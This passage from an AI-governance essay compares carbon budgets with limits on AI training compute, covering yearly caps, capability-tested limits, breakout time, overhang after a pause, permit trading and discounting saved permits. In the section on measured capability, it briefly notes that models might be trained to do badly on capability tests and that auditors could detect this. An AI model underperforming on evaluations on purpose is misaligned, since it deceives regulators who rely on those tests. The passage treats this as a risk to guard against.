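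The yearly cap would cover both experiments and final training runs. If better methods come mainly from experiments, the cap would slow the growth of efficiency (A) as well as the growth of training runs. A per-run threshold alone would leave most of this compute unrestricted, since final runs use only about a tenth of it.

The aim is to slow progress rather than stop it, so the cap might rise over time, and companies could get a higher one with an approved safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough). The tax would slow progress less as methods improved, because each unit of compute would be worth more and companies would pay more for it. felipecalerof sees this as partly an advantage because some progress could continue instead of building up behind a fixed limit.

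Even if a cap keeps each company's experiments small, efficiency (A) may keep rising for all of them, because companies can learn from published research and from one another. felipecalerof accepts that this might require a cap on the whole field. A company might also evade its cap by splitting into several legal entities or labeling research as customer use. An auditor could check this roughly by subtracting the compute used for customers from all the compute the company owns.

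### Limits tied to measured capability

A regulator would not need to know A if it measured capability directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a version of this. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The government would measure the capability of the best models, including unreleased ones, and change the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

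Without those adjustments, the limit would loosen even if methods did not improve. Suppose a company cuts research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute, while its total compute quadruples every year. After 20 months, 5 percent of its compute is as much as 50 percent was at the start. Measuring capability would reveal this, along with any improvement in methods.

But capability tests can only come after training. MIRI prefers FLOP thresholds for this reason, since a government can enforce them before a dangerous model exists. A government could combine the two approaches by using tests on current models to set the compute limit for the next ones. The limit would still loosen between revisions. At g = 3, it would loosen by a factor of 3 if the government revised it yearly and by about a third if quarterly. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks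 auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumps.

The same proposal offers two alternatives to fixed percentages. The first would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training, which would weaken the feedback from better models to better methods. Under the second, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would cap that risk at, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A risk cap could account for better algorithms, but this would depend heavily on the assessors' judgment.

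Governments could also choose a limit by how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability. Arms-control experts call this breakout time, and the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted it to be at least a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how such a margin shrinks during a pause, using a model in which two countries stop advancing AI but keep adding chips. If the country that is six months behind secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed two years later, it would need less than six. The agreement in this example holds until about month 19, when enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32.

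Gan's figures are illustrative and reflect growing computing power, not a separate trend in algorithms. Secret improvements in methods would shorten the breakout time further. To keep it constant, governments would have to limit the number of chips or lower the permitted level of capability during the pause.

### What happens when a limit ends

Unused potential, called an overhang, builds up under a limit. One result is a growing breakout risk. If the limit suddenly ends, developers may be able to use the overhang to build much more capable AI quickly.

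People disagree about how much faster AI would progress after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind where it would have been. Or developers might catch up with the level they would have reached without the pause. AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two.

felipecalerof expects a good deal of catching up. During a six-month pause on large training runs, chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, the same money pays for a larger run, and each FLOP in it achieves more. Those better returns also attract investment.

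AI Impacts gives reasons why catching up may be harder than this. A training run of 10^28 FLOP probably goes better if the developer completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, so a developer that skips steps may waste compute. A paused developer also loses some of the revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data that AI progress brings in. Over a longer period, hardware might fall behind too. felipecalerof points out that a five-year slowdown could reduce demand for chips, and chipmakers improve partly by producing in large volumes.

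*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how a pause affects the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. It assumes that this period takes 18 months at full speed and that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Under these assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only about five months. The same pause starting at month 12 delays it by about nine months, because developers have less time to catch up. In both cases, milestones just after the pause still arrive a full year late.

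AI Impacts thinks a faster restart is probably dangerous, because time is most valuable to safety researchers when they can study models close to the dangerous ones. In Gan's scenario, however, an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points from 75 percent, even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause, because developers then pass through the later, riskier levels faster. Pauses that start after about month 13 raise the risk. Gan notes that the benefit of an early pause could disappear if danger grows more than proportionally with the speed of progress, as people who worry about overhangs tend to expect.

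The size of the overhang depends on the type of limit. Suppose the largest runs would otherwise grow 5× a year, hardware keeps improving at its previous pace, and algorithmic efficiency, A, triples annually. If a fixed per-run threshold ended after three years, developers could increase their training compute by a factor of 5^3, or 125. Better methods would not add to the jump, because developers would already be using them. A threshold that falls to keep capability constant would have shrunk by a factor of 27, so the possible jump would be about 3,400-fold. Correcting a limit for rising efficiency therefore keeps capability lower but makes a sudden end to the limit more dangerous. The same problem arises once a cumulative budget is spent, if hardware and methods keep improving while nobody may train.

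A larger overhang also makes the limit harder to enforce, as felipecalerof points out, because more actors would be able to break it and each would have more to gain. Raising the limit gradually would release some of the overhang in a controlled way. AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for what comes after a ceiling, and suggests a gradual increase or safety tests for large runs instead of a fixed expiry date. AI Futures Project worries most about international agreements, which could leave much compute unused for years and lead to very fast progress if they collapsed. Its plan for such an agreement includes mutually assured destruction of compute.

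### Would a cap make developers work harder on efficiency?

A developer that cannot use more compute has to improve its methods to get a better model. A cap might therefore make efficiency rise faster, which would offset part of the cap's effect. Barnett considers it plausible that strict caps would shift research toward methods that take little compute to discover and work well in small training runs. Past innovations do not show how well researchers could adapt to a cap, because leading labs have had plenty of compute.

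A long-term compute cap could change the direction of research as well as its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T, so if compute stops growing, capability eventually levels off at T². On this view, past algorithms may have favored large runs because developers expected compute to keep growing. Under a cap, developers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and capability might not level off.

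AI Impacts doubts that developers would shift much effort to algorithms under compute limits. Better algorithms were already valuable, so it is unclear why developers would not have pursued them already. Staff who manage very large training runs may not be good at inventing new methods, and leading labs do not seem to lack money for algorithm research. Some improvements, probably including reasoning training, also appear only at scale.

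When compute is growing quickly, a developer can wait for more chips instead of finding a better method. A cap would remove that option, an effect missing from AI Impacts' argument. But if the cap also covers experiments, researchers would have less compute to work with. Under the AI Futures Model's assumption about experimental compute, a tenfold cut would slow research to 40 percent of its previous speed, and researchers would have to become 2.5 times as productive in other ways to make up for it.

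A per-run threshold avoids that loss, because developers can move compute from their largest runs into experiments. But if experiments already use 90 percent of research and development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, moving the rest into experiments would increase experimental compute by only 11 percent. Under the same assumption, that would make research about 4 percent faster.

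## Which parts of carbon budgeting work for compute?

A regulator could count compute at least as easily as carbon. Most other tools of carbon budgeting work less well for compute, because they rely on a tonne of CO2 having nearly the same effect no matter who emits it or when. A FLOP achieves more in a later year or in a larger run, so saving, trading or sharing a compute budget changes the capability it allows.

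| Feature | Carbon budget | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| What the budget counts | Tonnes of CO2 | FLOP used for training |
| What turns it into the outcome | The share of CO2 still in the air, which changes slowly | The efficiency multiplier, A, which may triple every year |
| How long the outcome lasts | Warming stays roughly constant after emissions stop | A model lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy |
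| Contributions outside the budget | Methane, other gases and air pollution | Data, compute used to run models, and software built around them |
| Removal | Possible but difficult | Easy with one copy, impossible after publication |
| Effect of better efficiency | Less CO2 for the same output | More capability for the same FLOP |

### From a limit to a budget

Counting how much has been used carries over best. Christoph points out that cloud providers already record use by the chip-hour. Outsiders can also check a physical quantity more easily than a judgment about what a model can do. Converting chip-hours into FLOP adds some error because chips rarely run at full speed, but even a twofold error would be small compared with the uncertainty about A.

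The next step is to turn a limit on the outcome into a budget. *A framework to estimate and track remaining carbon budgets*, by Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, sets out the carbon version described earlier. It subtracts any warming still to come after emissions stop from the warming still allowed, then divides the result by TCRE.

Nobody seems to have published a similar formula for compute, but a simple one is easy to write. Let X be the most effective compute a regulator will accept, A_T the efficiency multiplier at the end of the period, and I the gain from compute spent when people use the model. In the worst case, a developer saves everything for one run at the end, so the budget has to be

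B = X / (A_T × I).

Suppose X is 10^30 FLOP, the period is five years, and heavy use of inference compute is worth a factor of 10. Then B is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP if A triples each year, and 10^24 FLOP if A grows tenfold each year.

Errors add up in the carbon formula. For example, an extra 0.1°C of warming from other gases would shrink the carbon budget by about 220 GtCO2. In the compute formula, errors multiply, so if a regulator misjudges the yearly growth in A, the error compounds every year.

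Contributions from outside the budget are also harder to predict for compute. Rogelj and colleagues estimate how much warming other gases will be causing when CO2 emissions reach net zero, because they expect that warming to stay constant or fall afterwards. The compute used to run models shows no sign of levelling off. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that answering OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day takes around 10^27 FLOP a year, roughly as much as training one of the leading models of 2026.

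The last row of the table may be the most important. Better efficiency helps a country stay within a carbon budget because CO2 is only a by-product of the electricity and transport people want. A compute budget is meant to limit capability, which is what developers want, so better efficiency makes the budget less effective by letting them get more capability from the same compute.

### Net zero

Any fixed carbon budget requires net CO2 emissions to reach zero eventually and stay there. Likewise, once developers have used up a compute budget with no end date, training has to stop.

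When CO2 emissions stop, warming roughly stops too. In *flat10MIP*, Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) ran climate models with emissions of 10 GtC a year for a century and then none. Temperatures stayed roughly stable even as CO2 in the air declined. In *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) explain this by fitting a simple model to ten of the larger climate models. In the fifty years after emissions stop, delayed ocean warming adds about 0.2°C, while land and sea absorb enough CO2 to remove about 0.2°C. The two effects cancel only on average, and temperatures in individual models drift slightly up or down.

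Stopping all training would freeze the parameters of existing models, but not what people can do with them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that an AI system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept tripling every year, users could use nine times as much compute on each task after two years.

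Compute has no counterpart to the 0.2°C of cooling. A model's knowledge of current events goes out of date, but a search tool can make up for much of that, and the model's other abilities do not fade. Researchers could also keep finding better methods on paper or in experiments small enough to go unnoticed, which would add to the overhang.

Small exceptions also matter more for compute than for carbon. If the world cuts CO2 emissions by 99 percent, the remaining 1 percent adds very little warming each year. But if A tripled each year, then in about four years a training run with 1 percent of the compute of today's largest run would match it. A developer also cannot offset a small training run the way a country could offset its remaining emissions, by removing the same amount of CO2 from the air.

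### Overshoot

If the world exceeds a carbon budget, it can undo at least part of the excess by removing CO2 later. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues tested this by running the models with emissions that gradually gave way to removal, until all the emitted CO2 had been removed. During removal, temperatures mostly stayed within about 10 percent of what a proportional relationship predicts, and the errors had no consistent direction. Forster and colleagues caution that the effect of removal probably mirrors that of emission for a small overshoot but less well for a large one.

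With compute, it matters whether a developer has borrowed from a later allowance or exceeded the whole budget. Suppose a developer uses an extra 10^26 FLOP this year and gives up the same amount next year. If A triples by then, the compute it gives up would have provided three times as much effective compute as the compute it borrowed. On the total-spending reading, the developer ends up with less effective compute than if it had waited, although it has a strong model a year sooner. A regulator who cares only about the final level of capability could therefore allow borrowing more safely than saving.

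Exceeding the whole budget is different for compute because training has no direct equivalent of removing CO2 from the air. The nearest is deleting the model, which takes minutes if the developer has the only copy, far less time than removing CO2. But the developer's staff still know how they built the model, any smaller models that learned from its output still exist, and training a replacement takes less compute every year.

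An overshoot in compute is close to permanent in the cases that would worry a regulator most. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. Training less afterwards doesn't undo the overshoot, because the budget was meant to limit the highest capability anyone reaches.

### Sharing a fixed total

Governments can divide a carbon budget among countries without changing the warming it allows. Ten countries that each emit a billion tonnes cause as much warming as one that emits ten billion.

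Dividing a compute budget changes the result, because separate training runs don't add up to one large run. Splitting a global cap equally among many countries therefore makes it stricter, unless an alliance pools its shares to train one model.

Past use is also a poor basis for shares. Bornstein and Bedi describe grandfathering, a rule in some carbon markets that gives each company allowances for a fraction of what it emitted in an earlier period. Applied to countries' compute use, this rule would give most of the budget to the United States and China. The usual objection is that early users have already taken more than their share. The size of that excess is clear for CO2, because an old tonne still counts almost in full, but for compute it shrinks as methods improve.

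A carbon share is also useful mainly to the country that holds it, whereas a country with no compute share could still use published models or pay for access to foreign ones. A compute share would matter most to governments that wanted the best model for military or commercial advantage. They would compare their shares with those of their rivals, so negotiators would be dividing up relative power as well as a limited resource.

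No published proposal seems to divide a fixed total of FLOP among countries. Christoph's proposal comes closest to addressing the interests of countries without large AI companies. A regulator would auction permits under a cap and spend some of the revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, but it would not divide the compute among countries.

### Permit trading

Christoph's proposal for tradable compute permits is modelled on the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Governments issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap. Emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47 percent. Under the proposal, random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

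The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would raise or lower that number. Suppose a developer with strong safeguards needs only half a permit per unit of compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP then requires permits for 5 × 10^25. This rewards safety work, but it also means the cap does not fix the total FLOP. If every developer earned the same discount, they could use twice as much compute under the same cap.

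Christoph warns against taking the comparison with carbon too far because "compute is not harm", and sees permits as one layer among several. A regulator would have to decide which runs are high-stakes and stop developers from splitting up their work to stay below the threshold. Christoph also mentions that governments could use the monitoring system to spy on private research, and that regulators could issue too many permits, as happened with carbon. Rising efficiency makes oversupply worse, because a number of permits that was right at the start soon becomes too many.

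Bornstein and Bedi instead want AI to use less energy and smaller companies to be able to compete. They propose a yearly limit on the power used to run models for customers. They leave training out because they think a cap on all AI development would be harsh and unrealistic. Companies would receive free allowances, partly because they might otherwise move to countries without a cap. An efficient company could sell the allowances it did not need.

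The number of allowances a company receives would be

A_i = O_i × B × C_i,

where, in their notation, O_i is the FLOP it uses, B is a benchmark for power per FLOP, and C_i is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough allowances for the FLOP it already uses. If it uses more FLOP, its later allowances grow too. The formula rewards efficient chips and data centers, but it does not hold total compute to a fixed level.

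Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under their system. In their model, a company weighs the benefit of extra FLOP against a running cost, a, and a permit price, b. It chooses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

where k describes how quickly performance improves with compute. Without permits, b is zero. If k is 1 and the permit price equals the running cost, the company uses about 71 percent as much compute as before. The number of permits does not appear in the result, so the proof shows that a price on compute reduces its use, as a tax would. For energy use, that may be enough. For a limit on capability, it isn't, because companies could respond by making each FLOP do more.

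Trading also works differently when the goal is to limit capability. Carbon trading moves emissions from one company to another without changing warming, whereas a company that buys compute allowances can use them to train a larger model. A regulator could prevent this with a per-run threshold, but this would remove some of the flexibility that makes trading attractive.

### The exchange rate for saved permits

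Carbon markets commonly let companies save unused permits for later years. A permit used later still allows one tonne of CO2, which causes about the same warming as a tonne emitted now. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save their AI allowances too, but their analysis covers a single year and doesn't model saving.

Carbon and compute permits also create different incentives to save. Seshadri (2018), in *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions*, finds that on the cheapest path to a fixed carbon total, the carbon tax rises at the rate of interest. If permit prices did the same, a company would earn only ordinary interest by holding permits. Positive interest rates also encourage countries to emit early and cut later. The owner of a compute permit, however, has a strong reason to wait, because each FLOP will do more later.

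To remove this advantage, a regulator could make saved permits shrink as methods improve. If A triples each year, a permit for 9 × 10^25 FLOP held for two years would have to shrink to one ninth, or 10^25 FLOP. That would provide as much effective compute as the full permit would have at the start.

Several northeastern US states used a cruder version of this rule in a permit-trading program for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to summer smog. According to *Progressive Flow Control Issues* (2004), the states worried that companies would use too many saved permits in one season. Once saved permits reached 10 percent of the region's budget, a company could use only some of its saved permits at full value. For each tonne it covered with the rest, it had to give up two permits.

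If a regulator issued the whole compute budget at the start and every permit shrank at the correct rate, developers could never get more than B of effective compute, measured with the starting year's methods. On the total-spending reading, they would get exactly B on every schedule, so the budget would be path-independent. But the regulator would then be budgeting effective compute instead of FLOP, and would have to know A. If it issued new permits every year, those would also have to shrink.

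The table shows what happens if a regulator wrongly assumes that A triples each year. Each entry is the effective compute that a saved permit provides, relative to using it immediately.

| True yearly growth in A | Saved for two years | Saved for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 3× | 1 | 1 |
| 6× | 4 | 32 |
| 10× | 11 | 412 |

If progress is faster than the regulator assumes, saving permits remains profitable. If it is slower, saved permits lose value and developers rush to use them. Even an accurate rate would encourage early training, because a developer would gain no effective compute by waiting and would lose time to its competitors. All the growth rates in the table are within the range of published estimates.

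It is hard to say who could set the rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any threshold come with a way to update it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such updates to be difficult, and would rather regulate large developers as companies than regulate models based on their compute.

Climate science has a good process for updating its budgets. Forster and colleagues revise the carbon budget every year, using more than 40 global datasets, and publish their code, so outsiders can check the reasons for changes. Even carbon budgets need substantial corrections. Their estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5°C is about 370 GtCO2 smaller than the official estimate that started from 2020. People have emitted about 250 GtCO2 of that difference since then, and most of the rest comes from a revised estimate of how much warming air pollution has been masking.

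A compute regulator would need confidential training records from the leading developers. It could then choose a few capability levels and measure each year how much compute the most efficient new models needed to reach them. This would be better than using public data, but it would mostly measure how fast developers catch up, which probably overstates progress at the frontier. Developers would also have a reason to hide their best methods, because revealing one would reduce the compute allowed by every permit they held. The simplest alternative is to let unused permits expire, which avoids the need for an exchange rate but turns the cumulative budget into a series of yearly caps.

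### A closer comparison with short-lived gases

Timing matters much more for short-lived gases than for CO2, and in this respect compute resembles them closely. Suppose we measure all past training compute by how many FLOP it would take to match with today's methods, and call the total Y. New training adds to Y at the rate c, while better methods keep reducing the value of old training:

dY/dt = c − Y ln g.

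Seshadri uses an equation of the same form for the amount of a gas in the air, where the gas decays with a lifetime τ. The equivalent lifetime for compute is 1/ln g, which is about 11 months if A triples each year and about 17 months if it doubles. HFC-152a has the closest lifetime of the industrial gases Seshadri lists, at about 1.4 years (17 months).

Seshadri finds that cumulative accounting works reasonably well if emissions of a gas rise and fall within about one lifetime of the gas. For HFC-152a, emissions would have to last only a year or so. By the same rule of thumb, a compute budget would have to cover less than a year when A triples annually. Even over 11 months, a developer that used its whole budget at the end would get 2.7 times as much effective compute as one that used it all at the start.

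The comparison with a short-lived gas fails once training stops. If people stop emitting such a gas, it disappears from the air and most of its warming fades. If developers stop training, existing models remain as capable as before, and Y falls only because matching them takes less compute than it used to. Timing therefore matters for compute much as it does for a short-lived gas, but the effects of compute last more like those of CO2.

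A regulator can cap yearly emissions of a short-lived gas and expect the resulting warming to level off. A yearly cap on training compute would not make AI capabilities level off unless the cap fell as fast as training methods improved.
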